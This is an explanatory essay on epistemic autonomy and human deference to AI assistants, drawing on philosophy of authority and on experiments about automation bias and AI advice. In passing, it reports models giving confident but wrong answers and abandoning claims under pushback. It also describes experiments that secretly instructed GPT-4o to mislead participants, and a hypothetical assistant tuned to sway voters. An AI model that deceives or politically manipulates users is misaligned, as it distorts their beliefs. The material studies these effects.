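# Epistemic autonomy and AI answers: deference, repeated misinformation and freedom of thought

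## What epistemic autonomy means and how AI answers might weaken it

Epistemic autonomy is the capacity to form, check and revise one's beliefs by one's own judgement, including judgement about whom to trust. It comes in degrees, because nobody works everything out alone and few people believe whatever they hear. Philosophers took the idea from ethics and political theory, where autonomy means directing one's own life, and have mostly applied it to reliance on other people, such as teachers and experts. Many people now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT instead. These assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce likely continuations of whatever the user types. They answer almost any question in fluent, confident prose, whether right or wrong. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).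 In the United States, 29% of adults use AI tools monthly for health information, up from 17% two years earlier, according to a poll published in June by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation.

Suppose one of those adults takes simvastatin to lower his cholesterol and likes grapefruit juice at breakfast. He has heard that the two do not mix, so he asks an assistant. The assistant confirms that grapefruit raises the level of the drug in the blood, explains the chemistry, and adds that leaving several hours between juice and tablet avoids the problem. This last part is wrong, because the juice disables an enzyme in the gut wall for a day or more. He already takes his tablet at bedtime, so he keeps drinking the juice. Ten days later he reads the same tip in a comment under a recipe, and then in a health newsletter, and by now it seems to him like common knowledge.

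### Thinking for oneself and taking someone's word

Whether the man gave up any autonomy by asking depends on the definition. Matheson and Lougheed, in *Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy*, collect several definitions from the philosophical literature, which suggest two different readings. On the strict reading, which the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker describes but does not recommend, an autonomous thinker "takes no one else's word for anything". The man failed that standard by asking the app, and he would have failed it equally by ringing a pharmacist. On the other reading, autonomy is self-government, and a person can govern his own thinking while relying heavily on others.

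Matheson, in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, develops the self-government reading through two caricatures. The Maverick takes nobody's word and so knows very little. The Codependent hands over nearly every question, including the question of whom to ask. The autonomous person falls between them and judges well when to think a matter through, when to defer, and to whom. Matheson ties autonomy more to how people inquire than to what they believe, since people cannot simply decide to believe something. In the grapefruit case, for example, the man had little direct control over whether the reply convinced him, but he could choose whether to also read the leaflet in the tablet box or ring the pharmacist.

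Matheson and Lougheed also quote a test from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon that is easier to apply. An autonomous person may rely on someone else's judgement, but must be ready to give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct, and must weigh it against contrary evidence. The man could say that the assistant had been right about his medicines before, which carries some weight. He would have a weaker reason if he could say only that the answer read well.

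Deference here means adopting a source's answer because the source gave it, not because one has assessed the reasons for it. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), people facing hard questions defer to whatever they believe is more capable than they are. People routinely defer to calculators, and this is generally accepted. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, distinguishes between letting an AI's output replace one's own reasons and adding it to those reasons. The man's own reason was the warning he had heard somewhere, and the reply replaced it.

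### Accepting too much

Deferring to a right answer usually does no harm. Overreliance is a narrower term than deference and means accepting AI output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as something people do, as distinct from the trust they feel. A person can doubt an assistant and still copy its answer because a deadline is close. The paper also distinguishes overreliance, which is a failure in a single instance, from overdependence, a standing habit of letting the machine do what one could do oneself. Because overreliance depends on the output being wrong, users often cannot tell when it is happening, and the man would have behaved the same way if the assistant had got the grapefruit question right.

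Automation bias, an older idea from research on cockpits and industrial control rooms, is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) adopts the standard wording, which describes it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The paper studies hospital software that alerts doctors when a prescription looks dangerous. A doctor who withholds a safe medicine because of a false alert makes an error of commission, while one who prescribes a harmful medicine because no alert appeared makes an error of omission.

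*Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, predicted that doctors who consult them would also fall into automation bias. The grapefruit man made an error of commission, since he acted on bad advice. He would have made an error of omission if he had pasted in his full list of medicines, asked for any problems, and taken the lack of a warning as an all-clear. Errors of omission may be harder to guard against with a chatbot. Prescribing software checks for a set range of hazards, so when no alert appears, it is fairly clear which hazards were checked. A chatbot may give no warning only because nothing in the question brought the hazard up.

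Two more terms describe how much of the thinking people do themselves when they use a tool. Cognitive offloading is handing a defined mental task to a tool while still directing and judging the result, as with a calculator. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, as if it were one's own. The same assistant can be used either way. A nurse who has it convert a patient's weight from pounds to kilograms, and who would notice if the number went up instead of down, is offloading. The man who tells his brother-in-law the several-hours rule as something he knows has surrendered. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people's accuracy rose and fell with that of the AI they could consult. Shaw and Nave interpret this pattern as characteristic of surrender, but people who had sensibly decided that the AI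 reasoned better than they did might show the same pattern.

### Why a smooth answer feels true

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person reads and understands a statement, and people can mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, give the usual explanation, which is that fluency and truth often go together in ordinary life, so people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth. But a statement can be easy to process because it is part of a coherent argument, because it is set in high-contrast type, or because the reader has seen it before. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people are more sensitive to the feeling of ease than to its cause.

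Psychologists use this to explain the illusory truth effect, the finding that people rate statements they have seen or heard before as truer than new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The explanation is less settled than the finding. *Illusory implications* presents both the fluency account and an older proposal by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert that people believe any idea they entertain by default and must "unbelieve" it afterwards.

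On either account, the recipe comment and the newsletter may make the grapefruit tip seem more credible than it should. They would be real evidence if each writer had checked the pharmacology. But if both writers got the tip from an assistant, their agreement adds no evidence, because the man has seen the same mistake three times.

Trusting fluent writing is riskier with language models because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, models present invented material in the same fluent and often confident language as facts. Training seems to be part of the cause. Developers commonly adjust a model towards the replies that human raters prefer, and raters often prefer a confident-sounding reply whether or not it is correct. Readers also tend to hear confidence in any plain statement that lacks a "probably". But Ibrahim and colleagues note that models do not express uncertainty reliably, so the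 absence of a hedge is poor evidence that an answer is right. Lange goes further, writing that AI systems do not show the hesitation or self-doubt that would put a listener on guard with a human expert. That is too strong for current chat assistants, which do hedge.

How well a cue indicates truth depends on how much more often it accompanies true statements than false ones. To use invented numbers, suppose that 90% of sound health pages on the older web were clear and detailed, but only 30% of unsound ones were. Clear, detailed prose then tripled the odds that a page was sound. If an assistant writes clearly and in detail in 99% of both its correct and its wrong answers, such prose doesn't change the odds that an answer is correct. The reader may still have other good grounds for trusting the assistant, such as its record on similar questions.

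Readers could once spot some poor sources by their bad spelling, vagueness and missing references, because polish and detail took effort and usually some knowledge of the subject. A model now supplies structure, assertive phrasing and citations with little effort from the user. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, argues that AI answers also gain credibility from the search engines, email programs and document editors in which they appear, and that the old page of search links at least prompted people to open several and compare them. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how the work of evaluating a claim moves from the system to the user while also becoming easier to skip. Better models may not solve this problem. Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become harder to detect as systems improve,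 because the output around them becomes more convincing.

### Four claims that need different evidence

Public debate about AI and independent thought tends to combine at least four claims: that people accept wrong answers, that repetition adds credibility, that the effects last or weaken ability, and that the influence violates a right. Evidence for one does little to support the others. Bailey's essay may be right on every point, but it moves within a few paragraphs from people trusting fluent answers, to a possible gradual decline in critical engagement, to a more fragile public sphere.

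To show that people accept wrong answers, researchers need questions with known answers, errors that they have planted themselves, and a comparison with people who work without AI. Ideally they also record what each person thought beforehand, because someone who agrees with a wrong reply may have believed it all along. For numerical estimates a common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

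Somebody who first guesses 100, gets 200 from the machine and settles on 160 has given the advice a weight of 0.6. A fair test includes good advice too, since rejecting a correct answer is also a failure. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that such measures carry over well to conversation, where influence can build over many turns without any single moment of accepting or refusing advice. Experiments with planted errors can show how people treat mistakes, but the harm in daily life also depends on how often assistants make them, which no refinement of the measure can show.

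Testing whether repetition makes a claim more credible requires a different design. Participants read a list of statements, then later rate a mixture of old and new ones on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". If the repeated statements are chosen at random, a higher average rating for them must come from the repetition. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports that the effect appears only when people were not concentrating on accuracy at the first reading. That could matter a good deal for AI. A man who asks an assistant about his medicine presumably wants a true answer, but he may still read the reply without considering whether it is true, so it is unclear whether the effect would occur. Direct evidence would have to come from studies in which people first read the statements in an assistant's reply.

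Researchers can test whether AI answers have a lasting effect on beliefs by asking people about those beliefs again after days or weeks. Testing whether AI use weakens ability is harder. It requires comparing how well people do a task without AI, after a period of using it, with the performance of similar people who did not use AI. A survey in which heavy users reason worse cannot show that AI is the cause, because weaker reasoners may be more likely to use AI in the first place.

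It also matters which skill declines. Ibrahim and colleagues grant that losing speed at mental arithmetic is a lesser concern, since calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow, whereas people need critical reasoning to decide whether a tool is right. Skills can decline even when the AI's answers are correct. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that the reliability of AI information removes the incentive to understand. A patient who receives the correct instruction and never asks why is safe for now, but no better able to judge the next piece of advice. This is an argument about incentives, and only tests of understanding over time could show how large the loss is, if there is one.

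Whether any of this influence violates a right is a legal question, which experiments alone cannot answer. Human rights law protects the forum internum, the inner sphere of thought, conscience and opinion, without exception, and the main evidence is the text of the treaties and how courts and other authorities have interpreted them. Matheson distinguishes epistemic autonomy as a trait of character from epistemic autonomy as freedom from interference in one's inquiry. The grapefruit man may have shown too little of the trait without anyone interfering with his inquiry, much as a pharmacist's honest mistake misleads a customer without violating his freedom of thought. A company that quietly tuned its assistant to move voters towards one party would be a harder case. Experiments would then help establish how strong the influence was, and the company's internal records would help establish its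 purpose.

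## Philosophical arguments: when relying on a machine is compatible with thinking for yourself

### From self-reliance to trust in others

In his 1784 essay *What is Enlightenment?*, Immanuel Kant blamed laziness and cowardice for so many adults letting others think for them. He called their condition tutelage, the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from someone else. He thought people were at fault for it when they had the ability but lacked the resolve. His examples include a book that understands for its reader and a physician who decides what someone eats. An assistant that decides whether a man may drink grapefruit juice with his tablets would fit this list, except that he could not have worked out by reasoning how long the juice disables an enzyme. Kant's criticism applies better to the man's failure to read the leaflet that came with the tablets than to his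 decision to ask.

Some people go further than Kant and regard every act of deference as a loss, a view philosophers call epistemic egoism. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) distinguishes extreme egoists, who presume that other people are unreliable, from standard egoists, who believe others once they have shown that they are reliable. The obvious objection is that everyone already defers to doctors and encyclopedias, and that an extreme egoist would have to learn pharmacology before taking any medicine. Egoists can reply that gaining true beliefs is sometimes worth losing a little autonomy, but that people would be better off if they could gain those beliefs without deferring.

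Zagzebski denies that trusting other people has any such drawback. People cannot prove that their own memory and reasoning are reliable without using them, so everyone has to trust them to some degree without proof. Other people have faculties of the same general kind, so it is inconsistent to trust one's own by default and demand proof from everyone else. Another person's belief is always some reason to believe the same thing, though often a weak one that other evidence outweighs.

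Some people are also better placed than others to reach the truth. Zagzebski adapts an account of political authority by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. On this account, a source has authority for someone who conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach a true belief by believing the source than by trying to work the matter out themselves. Believing on authority is then part of governing oneself, because the person used their own judgement to choose the authority. Zagzebski also makes a stronger claim, the pre-emption thesis, that the authority's belief should replace the person's other reasons on the question rather than be added to them.

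Zagzebski wanted to defend traditional authorities, including the Catholic Church, and not all of her argument applies to language models. She bases default trust in other people on their similarity to oneself, and it is far from clear that a program trained to continue text is similar in the relevant way. But her test for authority compares only the chances of reaching the truth, and a machine could pass it. So someone who accepts her whole argument might still treat a machine as the standard egoist treats people, and check its track record before trusting it.

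### Whether a machine can be an authority

The philosopher Rico Hauswald thinks that a language model can be an authority, a view that Mizrahi (2025) explains and attacks in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*. On the standard view, an authority must know or understand its subject far better than a novice does. Knowing requires believing, and critics say that language models have no beliefs. Yet people relate to these models much as novices relate to experts. To resolve this conflict, Hauswald says, we could deny that models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the standard view. He chooses the last. On his account, deferring to a model means treating its outputs as strong enough signs of the truth to base beliefs on, and the outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably connected with the truth.

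Mizrahi objects that models are "bullshit machines", in the philosophers' sense of producing statements without regard to whether they are true. But a barometer has no regard for truth either, and people sensibly rely on one to predict the weather. On Hauswald's definition, whether the objection succeeds depends on how reliable a model is on a given kind of question, which researchers can measure. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. They may be right about what expertise means, but someone can decide whether to believe an answer without settling whether the system is an expert.

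Mizrahi's other objection is that a model cannot take responsibility for its outputs. Sparrow et al. (2025) similarly argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if some person accepts responsibility for them. A doctor, unlike a model, can lose her licence for bad advice, so her patients can count on her having a reason to be careful. But requiring someone to accept responsibility seems too strong a condition for all justified belief. If an old thermometer in a rented flat has matched the forecast every day for a month, the tenant has good reason to believe it, whether or not its maker would take responsibility for its readings.

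The comparison with doctors and encyclopedias therefore shows that deference itself can't be what is wrong with relying on AI, but not that AI is as safe to defer to. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) points out that skilled users of other technology know the signs of failure. A radiologist can see that a patient has not held his breath for the whole scan, and will pause it. Pilots memorise what to do when each indicator lights up. Most AI systems give no comparable warning when a question falls outside what they handle well, so their users have little way of knowing when to check an answer.

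A patient can also ask a doctor whether she is sure. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on 14 language models, using 2,310 scripted scenarios in which a simulated user challenged an answer with remarks such as "That's completely false" but gave no new evidence. GPT-5.2 abandoned its original claim in 0.8% of its replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Whether a model keeps its answer when challenged this way therefore depends a good deal on the model, and is weak evidence about whether the answer was right. In health advice, 57% of the replies deferred to someone else's authority, often by recommending a doctor.

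Readers of an encyclopedia also all see the same entry, so anyone who knows better can point out a mistake to the others, whereas an assistant's reply to one user may never reach anyone else. Koralus (2025) makes a related point in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, arguing that if health warnings are personalised, so that one shopper sees a warning on a sugary drink and another does not, the two have no common experience from which to argue about the policy.

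### Accepting every answer or checking some

Even if a machine qualifies as an authority, its user may still ask whether to follow it outright or weigh its answers against other reasons. Philosophers call the case for following it outright the track-record argument. If a source is reliably more accurate than its user, any compromise, such as averaging their views, risks being less accurate than the source's view alone.

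Lange rejects this for AI and proposes that users treat outputs as one reason among others. He thinks a user should defer unless the question is outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has a reason that the system probably did not consider. In ordinary cases this leads to much the same result as pre-emption, but the user has to stay alert enough to notice when one of these conditions holds. Lange thinks that few current systems easily qualify as authorities, though some narrow medical-imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical testing. By that standard, the grapefruit man should not have deferred to a general assistant about a drug interaction.

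A hypothetical example shows when the track-record argument holds. Suppose a person working alone gets 70% of questions right, a machine gets 90% right, and their errors are independent. The person looks over every answer, suspects half of the machine's errors and 5% of its right answers, and works those questions out afresh, sometimes reaching the same answer as the machine. In the second column of the table, long disuse has lowered the person's own accuracy to 50% and the share of errors they notice to 20%.

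| Out of 10,000 questions | Skills intact | Skills faded |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's answers that are right | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Machine errors that the person repairs | +350 | +100 |
| Right answers that the person spoils | −135 | −225 |
| Final answers that are right | 9,215 | 8,875 |

With skills intact, checking raises accuracy from 90% to about 92%, so a half-measure can beat full deference. With faded skills it yields about 89%, which is worse than accepting everything. In general, checking pays when

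(1 − m) × d × p > m × f × (1 − p)

where m is the machine's accuracy, p the person's own, d the share of machine errors that the person notices and f the share of right answers that the person wrongly rejects. The left side is the rate of repairs and the right side the rate of spoiled answers.

The formula also lends some support to pre-emption, because as machines improve, a person checking them has fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil. If the machine is right 98% of the time, even the person with intact skills repairs only 70 errors and spoils 147 right answers. With these figures, checking does more harm than good once the machine's accuracy passes about 96%. The assumption that human and machine errors are independent also overstates the benefit of checking, since questions that are hard for the machine are often hard for people.

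But a person who never checks will not notice if an update makes the machine worse, or if its average accuracy hides poor performance on one kind of question. One solution is to check a sample of answers against a trusted reference and accept the rest. Another is to follow Lange's conditions, since a person who steps in only for a specific reason will override fewer correct answers than one who acts on general unease.

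Zagzebski's account faces a subtler problem when a person's skills fade. Her test for authority compares the source with the person, so a source can pass it more easily as the person gets worse. Someone whose judgement has declined through years of deferring may correctly conclude that he ought to defer. If AI use does weaken people in this way, the test will not detect it. A person who wants to avoid this decline has to consider how deferring will affect his later abilities, as well as whether the current answer is accurate.

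### Changing one's mind later

The calculation treats each question as settled once and for all, but beliefs often need revising. *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) is mainly about such revision. Coeckelbergh borrows the example of Claire, who grew up in a racist environment believing that white people are superior. She later learns that there is no scientific evidence for this and wants to give the belief up. Coeckelbergh names three ways AI might make that harder. A propagandist may use AI to target her with racist material. Algorithms may surround her with people who share her old view. Or AI may keep supplying her with statistics, such as a correlation between skin colour and success in her society, without explaining their causes. She is still free to change her mind, but doing so now takes more effort than keeping the belief.

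Doctors, encyclopedias and parents can also entrench errors, so Coeckelbergh's case would be stronger with evidence that AI entrenches them more. Most of his examples come from search engines and social media feeds, but a chat assistant could make it easier to revise beliefs. Claire can ask it for the best evidence against her belief at any hour and without embarrassment. Koralus cites an experiment in which dialogues with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Coeckelbergh himself says that AI is a problem only in combination with particular environments and users.

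Still, his example exposes a weakness in pre-emption. If Claire had accepted her racist teachers as authorities and set aside her own contrary reasons, such as her experience of Black classmates who did better than she did, she would have discarded the reasons she later needed. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey raised this objection about corrupt communities in general, and Lange thinks it is more serious with AI, because people may not notice how AI influences what they see. Zagzebski answers that the only test of a belief is whether it survives conscientious reflection, now and in the future. This answer helps only if people keep enough of their own reasons, and encounter enough contrary ones, to reflect on.

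### Holding a true belief and understanding it

Even if Claire's statistics were all correct, they would be of little use to her, because she would not know what explained them. A person can hold a true belief on good authority and be unable to explain it, apply it to a new case or notice when someone misapplies it. Kant's example of this is a book that understands for its reader. The egoist's strongest point is that nobody can understand something for someone else.

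It is also awkward for Zagzebski, because her pre-emption thesis applies even when the person and the authority agree. If a student proves a theorem and then hears from a famous mathematician that it is true, the thesis implies that she should now believe it because the mathematician does, and that her proof no longer counts among her reasons. Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, calls this approach "Hobbesian" and argues that it has problematic results. Lange finds the difficulty worse with AI, because a system that returns only a verdict gives its user nothing to replace the reasons he gave up. That is true of an image classifier that prints "malignant", but less so of a chat assistant, which gives reasons on request, though they may not be the ones that produced its answer.

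Defenders of deference can reply that nobody needs to understand everything. A traveller who wants to know when the last train leaves loses nothing by not understanding the timetable. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer who now produces better code with an assistant may lose some ability to code unaided without being harmed. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions and keep control of their own values. The distinction is sensible, but understanding often helps people get the facts right as well. If the grapefruit man had understood how the juice acts, he could have seen that leaving a gap of several hours would not help. In the calculation, understanding raises the share of errors that a person notices.

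Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, accommodate both points by treating autonomy as a matter of degree. After rejecting egoism in its extreme and weak forms, they name four features that people can have to different degrees: working things out oneself, trusting others for good reasons, forming beliefs without bypassing one's own abilities, and believing conscientiously. Asking a doctor can therefore count towards autonomy, and so can understanding. In their example, Agnes has minimal autonomy when she uses the writing software Grammarly at age nine, and a great deal when she uses it as a professional editor. A natural explanation is that the editor, unlike the child, can tell a good correction from a bad one.

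This account explains why the same software can help one person and harm another, but a person may have some of the features without the others. Someone who consults a well-tested system for good reasons, but works nothing out herself, does well on one feature and badly on another, and it is not obvious that there is an overall score. Bracker and van Woudenberg also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which people keep an illusion of competence while becoming dependent. The faded checker in the table could be an example. He believes his own accuracy is still 70%, so he keeps correcting the machine and ends up with 89% accuracy when he could have had 90%.

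Koralus would change the machine instead of asking the user to resist it. He thinks people who refuse AI help will be overwhelmed by the decisions of modern life, while people who accept it risk having others steer their choices. He proposes an assistant modelled on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the important questions but leaves the conclusion to her. For example, a student may think that knowledge is true belief with a good justification. The tutor asks whether someone who reads the correct time from a stopped watch knows the time. Most people decide that this person doesn't, and they revise their definition. A student who does this has changed her view using her own judgment, even though the tutor raised the question.

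Koralus calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if it would stay the same whichever further questions, from an appropriate range, the person considered. A hungry customer in a hurry who orders a dish because the app marks it as popular has probably not reached equilibrium, since popularity would matter little to him if he stopped to think. Koralus asks only that people respond to questions that do arise, because asking questions endlessly would paralyse them.

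This proposal gives more weight to understanding than any of the others, but the comparison with doctors raises a problem for it. People often go to a doctor because they lack the facts, and the grapefruit man could not have worked out how long an enzyme takes to recover just by answering questions. He needed to be told, and then perhaps asked whether a gap of several hours would make any difference. Whoever chooses the questions can also steer the answers. Koralus grants this, noting that a sophist can look like a philosopher, and concludes that the assistant must itself be seeking the truth, but users would still have to judge whether it is reliable.

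An assistant's wording can be a further problem, even in an honest dialogue. In the conference paper *Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation*, Seidel (2026) warns that people may accept an assistant's formulation too early as the true expression of their own thought. A man with only a vague worry about a new housing estate might ask an assistant to put it into words, receive a fluent paragraph about traffic, and forget that he had been thinking about the view. Seidel adds that such dialogues may also help people consider reasons they would have missed.

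### When everyone asks the same source

The calculation above considered only individual accuracy. A group's majority can become less accurate even when each member becomes more accurate. If 101 people face a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. This is an instance of a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If all 101 instead copy one source that is right 90% of the time, each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the majority's falls from 98% to 90%, because everyone is wrong whenever the source is.

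The damage occurs even if only some people copy. If 21 of the 101 follow the source and the other 80 go on judging independently, the majority is right about 93% of the time. The 21 all vote the same way, and when the source is wrong the others usually can't outvote them. The harm comes from shared errors, not from copying itself. If the group splits about evenly among three sources, each right 90% of the time and with independent errors, the majority is right about 97% of the time. Using several different assistants therefore helps only as far as they make different mistakes.

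The 98% is an ideal, because people who read the same newspapers and went to the same schools share errors even without AI, as do doctors who learn from the same textbooks. The group also benefits only if something pools its members' judgements, such as an election, a jury or a scientific debate. No vote of 101 neighbours will correct the grapefruit man when he takes his tablets, so the accurate source may well be the better choice for a private decision like his.

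The egoist's position is partly defensible when judgements are pooled, because independent thinking can benefit other people even when it makes the thinker less accurate. Koralus argues that science and markets correct themselves because many people learn separately from their own contact with the world. Models trained on the same data may give highly correlated answers, which he says makes them an attractive target, because anyone who learns to influence one may influence many. Companies already sell services that help clients appear in ChatGPT's replies. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* similarly warns that using central AI systems against misinformation encourages overconfidence in fallible authorities, whether these are AIs or the experts who guide them. It favours using AI to support public argument among many human intermediaries.

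## Experiments on how often people follow wrong machine advice

### Early experiments in flight simulators

Researchers were already counting how often people obey faulty machines in the 1990s, when they worried mainly about automated cockpits. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared how people did on a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, each of the 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching a map and a set of gauges. Whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker on the map, the student had to press a particular button. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid sometimes made mistakes, and said that the gauges and map were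 always accurate.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions about another six, so that the experimenters could count errors of omission and of commission. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also obeyed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 and those without it to about 84, because the aid worked properly on the other 88.

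On average the students thought that 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94% were, so blind faith doesn't explain their errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring obeyed more wrong instructions. Skitka tried some remedies in a further experiment with 144 students. Working in pairs and adding the word "Verify" to every instruction did not help. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut the average number of wrong instructions obeyed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events that students missed.

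Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire message. They had heard beforehand about five other signs of fire to look for, and afterwards they wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough reason to act. In *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, some also remembered seeing signs that had never appeared. People who say they checked a machine's advice may therefore sincerely believe it and still be wrong.

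### What each measure counts

The simplest measure of deference is the follow rate, the share of a machine's answers that people adopt. The override rate is the share they reject. Neither rate shows whether the machine changed anyone's mind, since some people would have given the same answer without it.

Researchers who have recorded people's first answers can avoid this problem by looking only at cases of disagreement. They can then measure how often people switch to the machine's answer when it is right, and how often they keep their own when the machine is wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) calculated both rates in *Beyond AI advice*, using ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of those where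 they were right.

In every 100 cases, the AI was right in about 21 disagreements and wrong in about 13. Switching therefore corrected about seven answers and spoiled about three. Always following the AI would have corrected 21 and spoiled 13, for a net gain of eight instead of between four and five. In these tasks, people lost more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice.

For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), with 69 participants, the average weight was 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. The calculation excludes cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast, and counts weights below 0 as 0 and weights above 1 as 1. Without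 such rules, someone who guessed 100, heard 101 and settled on 105 would have a weight of 5. An average of 0.41 could mean that everyone moved 41% of the way toward the advice, or that 41% of people adopted it and the rest ignored it.

### Shaw and Nave's three experiments

The best-known recent experiments on deference to a chatbot are in a preprint that Shaw and Nave posted to the online archive SSRN in January 2026. They adapted seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people immediately think it costs 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20.

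In the first experiment, 121 people in a university laboratory solved the puzzles alone, while another 238 had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each question. They could ignore it or ask it anything. If they asked about the puzzle, hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chat window got 71.0% right when the AI was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one.

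People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The second figure overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have chosen the same wrong answer anyway. If we assume that the chat made no difference when people left it closed, the overall loss of 14.3 percentage points came from the 52.8% of questions on which they opened it. That is roughly 27 extra wrong answers per 100 such questions. People would probably have given the other 53 or so wrong answers per 100 without the AI.

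Even after this correction, the people in this experiment resisted wrong advice much less than those in Berger and colleagues' datasets. If they would have got about 46 of those 100 questions right alone, the AI led them to get more than half of those 46 wrong, compared with a fifth in Berger's data. One likely reason is that they had chosen to ask the AI, often because they were stuck. Berger's figure covers only people who already had an answer, and they tended to stick to it whether or not it was right. The AI also explained its answers, which can itself affect deference.

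Access to the AI also made people more confident. Average confidence was 65.3% among those working alone and 77.0% among those with the AI, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Average accuracy rose from about 46% to 51%, so some of the extra confidence was justified, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 20 points to 26. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI were not reliably less confident.

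The second experiment tested whether time pressure increases deference. Of 485 participants, about half had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the others had as long as they liked. On one puzzle without AI, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Participants with the limit opened the AI chat slightly less often and followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those without it, although Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to make people rely on the AI more. Participants with the limit also followed right answers less often, possibly because some ran out of time after opening the chat.

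A correct AI was still very useful to people in a hurry. Under the time limit, participants who opened the chat on at least two puzzles got 71.3% right when the AI was correct, while those who opened it once or never got 34.0%. When the AI was wrong, the frequent users got only 12.1% right. Participants chose how often to open the chat, so the comparison may partly reflect other differences between the groups.

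The third experiment had 450 online participants. About half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20.0%, and they also followed slightly more of its right answers. They were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, though they still accepted most of the bad advice. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the money and the feedback, because the same people got both.

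Rewards and feedback also improved people's own thinking, which complicates the result. Without AI, accuracy on the puzzle was 64.2% among people who received rewards and feedback and 42.4% among those who did not. A wrong AI lowered accuracy to 45.5% and 30.7%, losses of about 19 and 12 points. The difference between these losses could easily be chance, but there is no sign that motivated people lost less to bad advice.

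Across the three experiments, people who reported more trust in AI followed its errors more often. In the first, when the AI was wrong, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust had about a third the odds of answering correctly. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a two-minute intelligence test was associated with roughly double the odds, and enjoying effortful thinking had nearly as large an association. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so relying on the AI may have led them to report more trust in it.

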